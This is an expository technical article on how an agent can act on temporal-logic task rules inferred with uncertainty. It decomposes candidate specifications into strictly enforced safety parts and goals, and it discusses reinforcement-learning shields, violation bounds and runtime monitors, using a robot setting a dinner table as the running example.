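# Strict safety rules and expected goals: acting on temporal rules inferred with uncertainty

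## What are safety rules and liveness goals, and why would a machine be unsure of them?

Robots and software agents often have to infer what a task requires from examples or loosely worded instructions, because nobody has written the requirements down in full. Many of these requirements concern order and timing, such as avoiding something throughout the task, eventually finishing something, or doing one thing before another. Researchers write them as formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things unfold over time, and have built programs that infer such formulas from recorded behaviour. These programs usually produce a list of candidate formulas, each with a probability. One way to act on the list is to split each candidate into a part that prohibits something and a part that requires something to get done. The agent then obeys the prohibitions from every candidate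 and, within those limits, does whatever is most likely to complete the task.

Setting a dinner table is a common test case. Suppose a robot has watched people do it, and the plate always went down before the bowl. That order could be a rule, or people could just have happened to do it that way. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, raise the same doubt about a teacher who always places the dishes before the cutlery, which might be a social convention or a coincidence. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, recorded 71 demonstrations of people laying a table, and these contain both kinds of regularity. In some of the layouts the bowl stood on a small plate and the small plate on a large one, so the plates had to go down before the bowl. The fork did not have to go down before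 the spoon, but it did in all but four of the recordings. A robot that sees only the movements has very little evidence of which order is required.

### Traces and temporal operators

A trace is the sequence of true and false facts that an agent's behaviour produces over time. For the table, let p stand for "the plate is in place", b for "the bowl is in place" and c for "a wrist is too close to the centrepiece". A short run might begin with all three false, continue with p true, and end with p and b true. The theory works with endless traces. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the usual way to extend a run that stops, which is to repeat its last state for ever. If a robot switches itself off beside a bare table, the table therefore stays bare for ever in the trace.

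Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977. It combines such facts with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). It also adds operators that range over the steps of a trace, and four of these operators matter here.

- G, "always". G ¬c holds if the wrists stay clear of the centrepiece at every step.
- F, "eventually". F p holds if the plate is in place at some step, however late.
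- U, "until". ¬b U p holds if the plate gets into place at some step and the bowl is not in place at any step before that.
- W, "weak until". ¬b W p keeps the bowl off the table for as long as the plate is missing, but the plate need never arrive.

(The "until" that Shah and colleagues print is slightly stricter, since its left side must still hold at the step where the right side comes true. The difference shows only in edge cases, such as a plate and a bowl that land in the same step.)

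### Safety, liveness and co-safety

The words "safety" and "liveness" come from the study of programs whose processes run side by side. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called a property a safety property if it states that something will not happen, and a liveness property if it states that something must happen. In his running example, one process puts messages into a buffer while another takes them out. It is a safety property that the first never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one. It is a liveness property that a program given correct input eventually terminates. Lamport later said that he generalised two older notions, partial correctness (if a program stops, its answer is right) and termination, because few multiprocess programs are supposed to stop.

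Lamport's wording is informal, and it took until 1985 for Alpern and Schneider to turn the second half of it into mathematics. They treat a property P as a set of endless traces, namely the ones that satisfy it. P is a safety property if every trace outside P goes wrong at some identifiable point, past which nothing can repair it. In symbols, with σᵢ for the first i steps of σ:

> if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every endless continuation β.

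Later writers call the fatal beginning σᵢ a bad prefix. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) illustrates it with a signal that must always be 0 or always be 1. Either value is allowed, but switching between them breaks the rule, so whether a step violates a safety rule can depend on everything that came before it.

Liveness is the opposite condition. P is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever fatal:

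> for every finite beginning α there is an endless continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

F p passes this test because any finite trace can be extended to a step where the plate is in place. The definition concerns sequences of facts, not what a particular robot can still do, so F p remains a liveness property even if the robot has smashed the only plate. Alpern and Schneider defend the definition by arguing that a looser one would admit some property that a finite run could make permanently impossible to satisfy. Such a run would be the irreparable "bad thing" that safety properties exclude, so the property would be partly a safety property.

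Liveness is a rather broad category for task goals. The rule that someone must refill the water glass again and again forever (G F r, where r is a refill) is a liveness property, but no finite number of refills fulfils it. Most tasks have goals that can be completed. Logicians call a property co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a finite beginning after which any continuation satisfies it too. F p is co-safe because once the plate has been in place, F p holds whatever happens next.

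A co-safe formula, however, is not always a liveness property. The ordering rule ¬b U p is co-safe because once the plate arrives with no bowl before it, the rule is fulfilled for good. It is not a liveness property, because a bowl that arrives first violates it for good. Shah and colleagues give grammars that sort formulas by their operators, provided that negation applies only to single facts. Formulas built with F and U (and X, "at the next step") are classed as co-safe, and formulas built with G and an operator called "release" are classed as safe. Weak until is also safe, since ¬b W p can be rewritten with release. But strong until is classed only as co-safe, so a designer who sorted clauses by grammar would file "no bowl until the plate is down" under goals and lose the prohibition it contains.

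### Taking a rule apart

The prohibition can be recovered by splitting the rule:

> ¬b U p = (¬b W p) ∧ F p

The first part, the weak-until, is a safety rule, and the second, F p, is a co-safe goal. If the plate arrives at step 2 and the bowl at step 4, both parts hold. If the bowl arrives at step 2 with no plate on the table, the weak-until part fails at that step, and a plate arriving at step 3 does not repair it. If nothing ever arrives, the weak-until part holds throughout and F p fails, but no observer could have declared that failure at any step, because the plate might always have come at the next one.

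Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof treats two traces as close if they agree for many steps from the start. A trace σ is then a limit of P if, for every n, some trace in P has the same first n steps as σ. For example, runs in which the plate arrives at step 1, step 10, step 100 and so on all satisfy F p, and they agree for longer and longer with the run in which the plate never arrives. That run is therefore a limit of F p, even though it violates F p.

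The safety part of a rule P is the set P̄, which consists of P and all of its limits. P̄ is a safety property because any trace outside it has some finite beginning that no trace in P shares, and no continuation of that beginning is in P̄. It is also the strongest safety property that P implies. Any safety property that holds for all of P must also hold for its limits, because every finite beginning of a limit is shared by some trace in P and so cannot already violate the property.

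For the other half, let L contain every trace except those that are in P̄ but not in P. The traces common to P̄ and L are then exactly those of P. It remains to check that L is a liveness property, so take any finite beginning. If some trace in P continues it, that trace is also in L. If none does, every continuation lies outside P̄, and everything outside P̄ is in L. Either way a continuation exists, which is all that liveness requires. (The original argument is in the language of topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties the dense ones.)

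Applied to ¬b U p, this construction adds only the limit runs in which neither plate nor bowl ever arrives, so the safety part is ¬b W p. The goal L is F (p ∨ b), "eventually the plate or the bowl is in place", rather than F p, although either one combined with ¬b W p gives back the original rule. A rule therefore determines its safety part but leaves some freedom in the choice of goal. The choice matters only after the agent violates the safety part. A robot that has put the bowl down first has already satisfied F (p ∨ b), but it must still place a plate to satisfy F p. For a description of a task, F p is the more sensible reading.

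The split must use the strongest safety property, because otherwise it may not separate out any safety rule. Alpern and Schneider show in the same paper that any property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, provided the system has at least two states. One could therefore write "never touch the centrepiece" as a pair of goals, neither of which any finite run violates. Each goal is a weakened version of the rule. One also allows every run that ends up in some state for ever, and the other also allows every run that ends up in a different state for ever. No run can do both, so the pair is as strict as the rule. The same construction shows that two goals may each be attainable but impossible together. Any number of safety rules joined by "and", by contrast, make another safety rule.

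Splitting a formula clause by clause is not always enough either. Suppose nobody may serve soup once the stove is off, and somebody must serve soup at some point. The first clause is a safety rule and the second is a goal. Neither alone forbids switching the stove off before any soup is served, but together they do, because serving soup afterward would break the first clause. The safety part of the whole formula is therefore stronger than the safety parts of its clauses combined. A method that works on the whole formula avoids this problem. Every LTL formula can be translated into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads endless traces, and such a method exists for any rule that can. Manolios and Trefler recount that Alpern and Schneider later showed how to derive from such a machine one machine for the safety part and another for the liveness part.

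### Where the candidate rules come from

Bayesian specification inference, the method that Shah and colleagues built around the table-setting recordings, starts from a template. LTL has far too many formulas to search, so the method considers only those of the form

> φ = φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order

The global part lists facts that must always hold, such as "the wrists are clear of the centrepiece". The eventual part lists subtasks that must get done if a condition π applies; in the table-setting task, π is true if the meal being served calls for that piece. The order part lists pairs of subtasks where one must come before the other. It includes indirect pairs, so "large plate, then small plate, then bowl" yields three clauses. The method takes as given the facts and the procedure that extracts them from the motion-capture data, so the only uncertainty is which clauses belong in the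 formula.

Writing τ for a fact that must always hold and ω for the completion of a subtask, the template's clauses divide as follows.

| Clause | Formula | Safety part | Goal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | G τ | G τ | none |
| Eventual | π → F ω | none | π → F ω |
| Order | π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁) | π₁ → (¬ω₂ W ω₁) | π₁ → F ω₁ |

Here splitting clause by clause is safe, at least logically. The template does not allow circular orders, so as long as the facts can vary independently, any run that has broken no safety part can still finish everything in a permitted order. Only the order clauses have both a safety part and a goal part, and the goal part is easy to overlook. If the machine wrongly infers that the fork must precede the spoon, the mistaken rule forbids placing the spoon first and also requires placing the fork whenever the meal calls for one, even if no eventual clause already included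 it.

The inference then uses Bayes' theorem, in which the posterior probability of a formula is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the demonstrations under it. The prior is a procedure for generating formulas at random. It includes each possible global fact and each possible subtask with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues try three procedures for ordering the subtasks. The first puts them all in a single sequence. The second shuffles them and cuts the sequence after each item with probability 0.3, which leaves several chains with no constraints between them. The third builds trees in which a subtask must precede everything below it but can come before or after its siblings.

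For the likelihood one would ideally know how people move when they follow a given rule. Lacking that, Shah and colleagues count clauses. A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ possible patterns of true and false clauses, which they treat as equally likely, and this leads them to compare two candidates on a demonstration that satisfies the first by the ratio

> 2^N₁ / 2^N₂ if the demonstration also satisfies the second, and 2^N₁ / ε if it does not.

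So when two candidate formulas both fit the demonstrations, each demonstration shifts support toward the more restrictive one. The constant ε penalizes misfits. It is intended to make one demonstration that violates a formula cancel the support of four that satisfy it, so a candidate can survive a few contrary examples. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a later paper from the same line of work, uses the same template and way of counting.

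No one can compute the posterior over all such formulas exactly, so a sampling program moves from formula to formula, visiting each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The program draws 10,000 samples and outputs a list of distinct formulas, each with a probability equal to its share of the samples. Shah and colleagues computed one such list from 30 of the table-setting demonstrations and later used it for planning. It contained 25 formulas, and the true rule was only the fourth most probable.

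*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) also defines a posterior over rules, based on how much more often the demonstrator satisfies a rule than random actions would, but its algorithm searches for and returns only the most probable rule rather than keeping the whole list. If the table-setting robot had done the same with its 25 formulas, it would have discarded the true rule. Better evidence can shorten the list. In a follow-up, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), the teacher labels runs as acceptable or unacceptable, so the learner sees some mistakes as well as good examples.

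Such lists can also come from sources other than demonstrations. An instruction in ordinary language may translate into more than one formula, and several experts may each supply a different one. Shah and colleagues, for example, imagine two culinary experts with strong and opposite views on the order of dishes and cutlery. When experts disagree, there may be no single true rule to discover, and the weights then represent how much each expert's view should count.

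The planning paper illustrates this with two candidates. In the letters used above, the first is G ¬c ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U p), with probability 0.3. It requires the robot to keep clear of the centrepiece and put down the bowl, but not before the plate. The second is G ¬c ∧ F b, with probability 0.7, which drops the condition about the plate. Both safety parts contain G ¬c, and the first adds ¬b W p. Both goals contain F b, and the first adds F p. A robot that places the plate and then the bowl satisfies both candidates. A robot that puts down the bowl and stops has done what its teachers wanted with probability 0.7, but with probability 0.3 it has broken a safety rule, and placing the plate afterwards can't undo that.

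## What does the proposal tell an agent to do, and what does it guarantee?

Under the split, the robot obeys the safety parts of a whole set of candidate rules at once, so it guesses only about goals. If it instead followed only the likeliest candidate, it would risk breaking the true rule's prohibitions whenever that candidate was wrong.

To state this exactly, call the candidates φ₁, …, φₙ, their posterior probabilities w₁, …, wₙ and their safety parts S₁, …, Sₙ. The designer picks the strict set K, which may contain every candidate or leave out the least probable ones. A policy π is a method for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. The agent should follow the policy that solves this problem:

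> maximise Σᵢ wᵢ · Pr(the trace of π satisfies φᵢ)
>
> subject to: every trace that π can produce is in Sᵢ, for every i in K.

The sum is the expected completion, which is the total probability of the candidates whose goals the robot fulfils, averaged over chance in the environment. A candidate counts as completed only if the robot also keeps that candidate's safety part. The constraint already ensures this for candidates in K, so the robot only has to plan for their goals. The robot may not violate the constraint for any gain in expected completion, however large.

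The agent merges the lists of safety rules and must obey every rule, so the permitted traces are the intersection of the sets Sᵢ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a specification made of several properties in the same way. Calling this "obeying the union of the safety rules" can mislead, because it could be read as the union of the permitted traces. That would be a far weaker requirement, since an agent could meet it by obeying any one of the rules, and it would permit everything if a single candidate prohibited nothing.

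### A table with a vase

Suppose the demonstrations leave three candidates. As before, p and b mean that the plate and the bowl are in place. Let k mean that the fork is in place, and v that the robot is passing the vase. The fork is in a drawer that the robot can reach only by passing the vase.

| Candidate | Probability | Formula | Safety part | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (¬b U p) ∧ F b | ¬b W p | F p ∧ F b |
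| B | 0.3 | (¬b U p) ∧ F b ∧ G ¬v | (¬b W p) ∧ G ¬v | F p ∧ F b |
| C | 0.2 | F p ∧ F b ∧ F k | none | F p ∧ F b ∧ F k |

With all three in the strict set, the robot must not put the bowl down before the plate and must never pass the vase. Its best option under those limits is to place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork in the drawer. The next table compares this with some alternatives.

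| Behaviour | Candidates satisfied | Expected completion | Chance of breaking the true safety part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, bowl | A, B | 0.8 | 0 |
| Plate, bowl, fork | A, C | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Bowl, plate, fork | C | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Nothing | none | 0 | 0 |

Fetching the fork fulfils the goals of all three candidates but breaks B on the way, so B's probability doesn't count towards the expected completion of fetching it. In this example the permitted behaviour also has the highest expected completion, but that depends on the probabilities. If B had probability 0.1 and C had 0.4, skipping the fork would complete the task with probability 0.6 and fetching it with 0.9, but a robot following the split would still skip it.

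No published paper appears to state and test this whole policy, but its parts appear in separate lines of work. Shah and colleagues plan with a weighted list of formulas, but they score each formula as a whole. *The Logical Options Framework* (2021) divides a task formula into a safety part and a liveness part and lets a designer guarantee safety without guaranteeing liveness, but it starts from one known formula. The closest work is probably *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), in which Corsi, Mallik and colleagues prepare in advance for every combination of a given list of safety rules. However, they attach no probabilities to the rules, and the rules that apply become known while the robot is running.

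### Building the shield

The construction begins by extracting the safety parts. A designer can read them off clause by clause for Shah and colleagues' template, but otherwise needs the automaton method. (*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) extends the safety-liveness decomposition to quantitative properties, such as response times.) *The Logical Options Framework* warns that subgoals may unexpectedly appear in the safety parts. For example, the order rule ¬b W p is a prohibition, but whether it still applies depends on whether the robot has achieved the subgoal of placing the plate.

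Each safety part then becomes a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace step by step and enters an error state on a violation. The automaton for ¬b W p has three states: "waiting" (there is no plate yet), "released" (the plate has arrived, and the bowl is allowed at any point from then on), and error. The automaton for G ¬v has only one safe state. Running the automata side by side enforces all the rules together, and the combined machine enters an error state as soon as any one of them does.

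An automaton detects violations, but to prevent them the agent must also know where its actions lead. The next step therefore combines the automata with a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues require only a coarse, finite model, but it must be conservative, meaning it must include everything the real environment might do. The combination is a game in which the environment chooses what the agent observes, the agent chooses an action, and the agent wins if the play never reaches an error state.

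Solving this game yields the winning region, the states from which the agent can keep obeying for ever. The standard procedure, which Corsi and colleagues also use, starts with all the safe states and keeps deleting:

> W₀ = the safe states
>
> Wₘ₊₁ = the states in Wₘ that have at least one action whose every possible outcome is in Wₘ

In a finite game, the deletions must eventually stop, and what remains is the winning region. Suppose a slippery rug lies in front of the vase, and a robot standing on it may slide past the vase whatever it does. Standing on the rug breaks no rule, so the rug is in W₀. The first round deletes the rug because no action there is certain to keep the robot from passing the vase. The robot can stay off the rug from anywhere else, so the second round deletes nothing more.

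Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this kind of foresight with a hot-water tank. The tank must stay below 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but six more litres could flow in before the valve may close, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The game used to compute this shield has 602 states.

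The shield now only has to look up which actions in each state are certain to lead back into the winning region. It permits those and blocks the others. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, while a post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. In the dinner table example, the shield at first blocks "put down the bowl" and "step on the rug", and once the plate is down it blocks only "step on the rug". Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, a violation would then remain possible whatever the agent did later.

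The agent must still pursue the goals inside the winning region. If the goals are co-safe, it can treat this as an ordinary reward problem, with a reward of wᵢ when candidate i's goals are complete. In the example, the robot would receive 0.8 when the plate and bowl are both in place and another 0.2 if the fork joined them, and its average total reward would equal the expected completion. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) solves the version with a single known formula, for a robot that knows only the probability that a fact holds at a place until it gets there. The paper reduces the problem to a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decisions whose results are partly random. With several candidates, the planner must track all their goals at once.

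An agent can also learn the goals by trial and error. Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning methods that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge behind a shield, provided the learner can see the shield's state as well as the environment's. The learner needs both because, under the order rule, whether a robot may put down the bowl in its hand depends on what happened earlier. Staying in the winning region doesn't ensure that the goals are met, since a robot can stay there forever without laying the table. Corsi and colleagues note that liveness rules, unlike safety rules, generally have no single most permissive controller from which to build a shield.

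One of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments used a task similar to the split's. A robot on a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order, without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Building a single shield for both safety rules took two seconds. The researchers compared a learner with this shield, an unshielded learner, and an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions. Only the unshielded learners collected negative rewards. The heavily penalised one also failed to reach the top score that the other two reached, so the penalties harmed its performance without reliably preventing unsafe actions. The experiment is good evidence that a shield can be combined with an ordered task, but it provides no evidence about uncertain rules, because the researchers knew both rules and gave the shield an exact model of the grid.

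New evidence may change which rules are in the strict set. Recomputing the shield each time could be slow, and preparing one for every possible subset of n rules would take 2ⁿ shields. Corsi and colleagues avoid both by building one shield per rule in advance and permitting only the actions that all the currently relevant shields permit. In some states the shields can have no permitted action in common, so a second step deletes those states and any others from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding them. In their robot navigation tests, this method was up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. Their rules all have the form "never leave this set of states". An order rule fits that form only after the designer adds its automaton's state to the description of the robot's situation.

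### When every action carries some risk

The shield described so far blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however small the chance. In an environment with enough randomness that may be every action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks instead. For each action a they compute val(a), the probability of a violation if the agent takes a and then behaves as safely as possible. With a strictness setting δ between 0 and 1, their shield permits a if

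> δ · val(a) ≤ the smallest val of any available action.

At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. If the safest action carries a risk of 1% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2%. If some action carries no risk, any δ above 0 permits only riskless actions, so a δ between 0 and 1 can allow additional actions only in states where every action carries some risk. Jansen and colleagues also loosen the shield temporarily when the agent stops making progress.

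Jansen and colleagues tested the method on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where being caught by a ghost counted as the violation, and computed risks over only the next ten steps. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the learner won 4% of its training games without the shield and 84% with it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, but the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. They explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep several ghosts from encircling the player.

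However, limiting the risk of each step does not limit the total risk. The calculation of val(a) assumes that the agent will be perfectly cautious after taking a, but the agent may take another risk at the next step under the same assumption. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the overall chance of failure must not exceed 0.1. Such a shield permits two risky actions in a row, and a policy that takes both exceeds the limit.

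Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can fully repair this. Suppose the agent may fail with probability at most 0.5, and a coin toss sends it into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that is certain to fail. An acceptable policy can take the failing action in one room but not in both. But a shield decides using only the agent's current room. Permitting the failing action in both rooms lets an unacceptable policy through, while blocking it in either room interferes with an acceptable one. They construct a similar case for every failure limit strictly between 0 and 1. The shields they propose are therefore compromises. Their "pessimistic" shield uses worst-case assumptions about the paths not taken and is safe, but in their experiments it permitted only the same actions as a classical shield. Their "optimistic" shield uses best-case assumptions, blocks very little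 and gives only a weak safety guarantee. Between the two, they build safe shields that become more permissive as records of the agent's choices accumulate.

The difficulty disappears when the limit is exactly zero, because the classical shield is then safe and never interferes with a safe policy, as long as the run starts in a safe state. The split sets the limit at zero for every rule in the strict set, so it only needs to check the current state and the proposed action. A designer who cannot achieve zero needs a more complicated mechanism. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) presents one that finds the highest-reward policy among those that satisfy a set of probability limits, and keeps to the limits during training as well. The limits can be nested, for example "with probability at least 0.9, never enter a state from which the chance of staying safe for ever is below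 0.6". The mechanism ran on a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 states. It solves the same kind of constrained problem as the split, but with a single rule that the designer knows to be correct.

### The bound on violations

The guarantee follows in a few lines. Let T be the true rule and let m be the total posterior probability of the strict set K. If T is in K, the shield enforces T's safety part along with the others, and every trace it lets through keeps that part. A violation of the true safety part can therefore happen only if T is not in K:

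> Pr(violation) ≤ Pr(T is not in K) = 1 − m.

If the environment is random and the shield can only keep the chance of breaking any enforced rule at or below ε, the bound becomes (1 − m) + ε.

With all three candidates in the strict set, m is 1 and the bound is 0. Leaving out B raises the bound to 0.3. The bound is often higher than the real chance of a violation. For instance, leaving out C gives a bound of 0.2, but the real chance is still 0 because C prohibits nothing. B alone would also be enough as a strict set, because its safety part includes everything that A prohibits. A sharper version of the bound therefore replaces m with the total probability of all candidates whose safety parts follow from the enforced rules, whether or not they are in K. This lowers the bound for the strict set {B} from 0.7 to 0.

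The probability in the bound reflects uncertainty about the true rule rather than chance variation between runs. Suppose m is 0.95 and the robot lays the same table every evening for a year. The robot never violates the true rule if the strict set contains it, but may violate it every evening otherwise. The chance of any violation during the year is therefore at most 5%, the same bound as for a single evening. The bound does not cover task completion, so a robot that does nothing also satisfies it.

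The derivation took several things for granted, and each can fail. Allowing for this, the honest bound is a sum:

> Pr(violation) ≤ Pr(T is not among the candidates) + Pr(T is a candidate but not in K) + Pr(the agent misreads a fact) + Pr(the environment model is wrong).

The inference program supplies only the second term. If a designer enforces all three candidates but thinks there is a 5% chance that the true rule is something else, a 2% chance of a misreading and a 1% chance of a faulty model, the bound is 8% rather than 0.

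**The true rule is not on the list.** A posterior adds up to 1 over the candidates even if the true rule is not one of them. The template of Shah and colleagues has no clause for a rule like the water tank's, which requires a valve to keep its setting for three seconds, unless somebody has defined a special fact for it. No number of demonstrations could add that rule to the list. Corsi and colleagues similarly assume that the rules that apply are among those given in advance. An unlisted rule is harmless if its prohibitions follow from those the agent already enforces. For example, if people care only about the vase and not about order, none of the three candidates is right, but a robot that enforces B's safety part still breaks no rule.

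**The posterior is overconfident.** The candidates' relative weights matter for safety only if the designer leaves some candidates out of K. Suppose the designer drops a group with a posterior probability of 2%. If such groups turn out to contain the true rule in one task out of five, the chance of a violation may be as high as 20%. In Shah and colleagues' list of 25 formulas, a designer who kept only the top three would have dropped the true rule. Because of the way they count clauses, when two candidates both fit thirty demonstrations and one has an extra clause, the likelihood favours the stricter one by 2³⁰, or about a billion to one. Thirty dinner tables laid by people with the same habit are much weaker evidence than that. This error tends to produce unnecessary prohibitions, which reduce the number of tasks completed but don't make the agent less safe. However, a true prohibition that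 the demonstrators often break can lose its probability just as fast.

There is further reason to doubt the probabilities if a neural network supplies them. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, review the usual methods for estimating a learned system's uncertainty and call the estimates "still not reliable". A designer can at least count how often the strict set contained the true rule on past tasks where that rule is known.

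**The agent misreads a fact.** The shield enforces rules about the trace that the agent records, which can differ from what happens on the table. A single mistake can disable an order rule. If the camera reports a plate that isn't there, the automaton for ¬b W p moves to its "released" state and stays there, so the shield permits the bowl from then on. If each step independently has a 1% chance of such a false report, the probability of at least one in fifty steps is 0.39.

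An ordinary shield cannot account for doubt about a sensor reading. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) computes the probability that each action is safe, given uncertain facts, and multiplies the agent's own preference for the action by that probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) extends this method to longer courses of action, because the earlier method evaluates only the next small step. Reweighting uses more information than an ordinary shield, but it is not strict. If an agent is indifferent between an action that is safe with probability 0.99 and one that is safe with probability 0.5, the reweighted agent still takes the second about a third of the time. To keep the split between safety rules and goals strict, a designer would have to block every action whose probability of being safe is below some high threshold,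 and then include the remaining risk in the bound.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove the shield correct only for environments that fit their model. If the environment does something the model excludes, their game moves to a "paradise state", where the agent has won and the shield permits every action. This makes sense mathematically, because no one can plan for moves that the model treats as impossible. In practice, the protection ends as soon as this happens, unless the designer adds a fallback such as stopping the robot.

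Learning the model from data helps, but if the agent relies on a single best estimate of each probability, statistical error undermines the guarantee. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a range for each probability and builds a shield that works even if an adversary picks the worst values in the range. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence, and the difference between that confidence and 100% belongs in the last term of the sum. In simulations for *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024), systems with shields built from data met their safety rules in every run, and one system in the more complicated setting could also keep returning to both of its target regions. However, *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) cautions that learning the dynamics with Gaussian processes, a common method, makes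 the guarantee depend on assumptions that are nearly impossible to check by experiment. A designer may therefore have no good way to estimate that last term.

**The run starts outside the winning region.** In this case the bound does not apply at all. If somebody switches the robot on while it is standing on the rug, every action may carry it past the vase, and the shield has no safe action to offer. If the bowl is already on the table and the plate is not, the robot has inherited a violation of the order rule. (When the candidate rules conflict, the winning region may even be empty, so that every start is a bad one.)

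A robot can also end up outside the region mid-task when new evidence adds a rule to the strict set. Corsi and colleagues face this problem when their robot discovers new obstacles. They treat everything the robot cannot yet see as forbidden, and keep the old shield in force until they find a new one that covers the robot's current position. This works because any obstacle the robot has not yet seen is in a place it has not yet entered. Rules inferred from demonstrations lack this guarantee, because the robot may already have broken a rule before adopting it. For example, it may put the bowl down first and only then learn that the order might matter.

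## Why enforce safety rules strictly but not liveness goals?

Under the split, the agent gives up a goal whenever it conflicts with a prohibition that might be real. An agent could also do the reverse: complete every candidate's goals and, within that limit, keep the chance of breaking a true prohibition as low as possible. At the table with the vase, the reversed policy would have the agent place the plate and the bowl and then fetch the fork. It would be certain to finish the task its teachers had in mind, but with probability 0.3 it would pass a vase it should have avoided. Under the split, the agent leaves the fork in the drawer, which guarantees that it breaks no rule but leaves the task unfinished with probability 0.2.

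Both policies are well defined, so logic alone gives no reason to enforce only the safety rules strictly. The usual reasons concern what a monitor can enforce, what an agent can undo, how rules combine, and what an agent can learn by trial and error.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

The oldest reason, from computer security, is that a monitor that works by stopping a program can enforce only safety properties. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor sees one run at a time, so whether a run breaks the policy must depend on that run alone. This excludes a ban on leaking secrets, for example, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have done if the secret had been different. The monitor also cannot allow a run that has broken the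 policy so far, even if later steps would fix it, because the program might stop first. Finally, if the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

Schneider's example is a seller who takes payment for a service. A monitor can enforce the rule that a seller who has been paid does nothing except serve that customer, but not the rule that a customer who has paid gets served. If the seller stops before serving the customer, the monitor can't make the seller continue, because it can only stop the seller.

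Such a monitor can enforce only safety rules, and not all of them. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety rule, since any violation is visible once the ten seconds are over, but the monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Stopping the program would work if the rule counted the program's own steps instead of seconds, because the count would stop too.

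A monitor that can delay, drop and insert actions can enforce more properties than one that can only stop a program. For example, it can hold back a payment until the seller has delivered the service, then release both, and cancel the payment if the service never comes. This ensures that every payment that takes effect comes with a service, which stopping the program alone could not guarantee. Such monitors can enforce infinite renewal properties. An endless run satisfies one of these properties exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are acceptable as they stand. Infinite renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

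This answers the general claim that monitors can enforce only safety, but it doesn't help a robot much. The result assumes that a program may do nothing, but a robot that does nothing when it should set the table has failed. It also assumes that the monitor can hide actions from the outside world for any length of time, but when a robot puts down a bowl, the action takes effect immediately. As Könighofer and colleagues point out, a monitor in a physical setting can't halt the environment and has to decide at once.

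A shield, however, has a model of what can happen next, which Schneider's monitors lack by definition. So it can enforce "never leave the water glass empty for more than a minute" by sending the robot to refill the glass in time. Schneider noted that knowledge of possible futures makes a monitor more powerful, but left open how much more.

### Shields that push an agent towards a goal

For a long time, researchers built shields almost entirely for safety rules. One obstacle, which Corsi and colleagues mention, was that goals generally have no most permissive shield. A robot that must eventually place the plate may wait any finite number of steps first, but a shield that permits every such delay also permits the robot to wait forever. Safety rules don't have this problem, because if every finite stretch of an endless run is acceptable, so is the whole run.

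The other obstacle was that shields were meant to interfere as little as possible. A shield that acts only when it must would never correct a robot that keeps putting off the plate, since the robot could always get to it at the next step. Designers therefore settled for preserving goals, meaning that the shield's safety corrections must not prevent the system from reaching goals it would have reached unaided.

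Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce the goals themselves. They start from a strategy template, a set of local instructions that an algorithm computes from the goal and a map of the possible moves. The instructions come in three forms:

- Unsafe actions, which the agent must never take.
- Co-live actions, which the agent may take only finitely often.
- Live groups, which are sets of actions. If the agent returns again and again to places where it could take an action from the group, it must also take one again and again.

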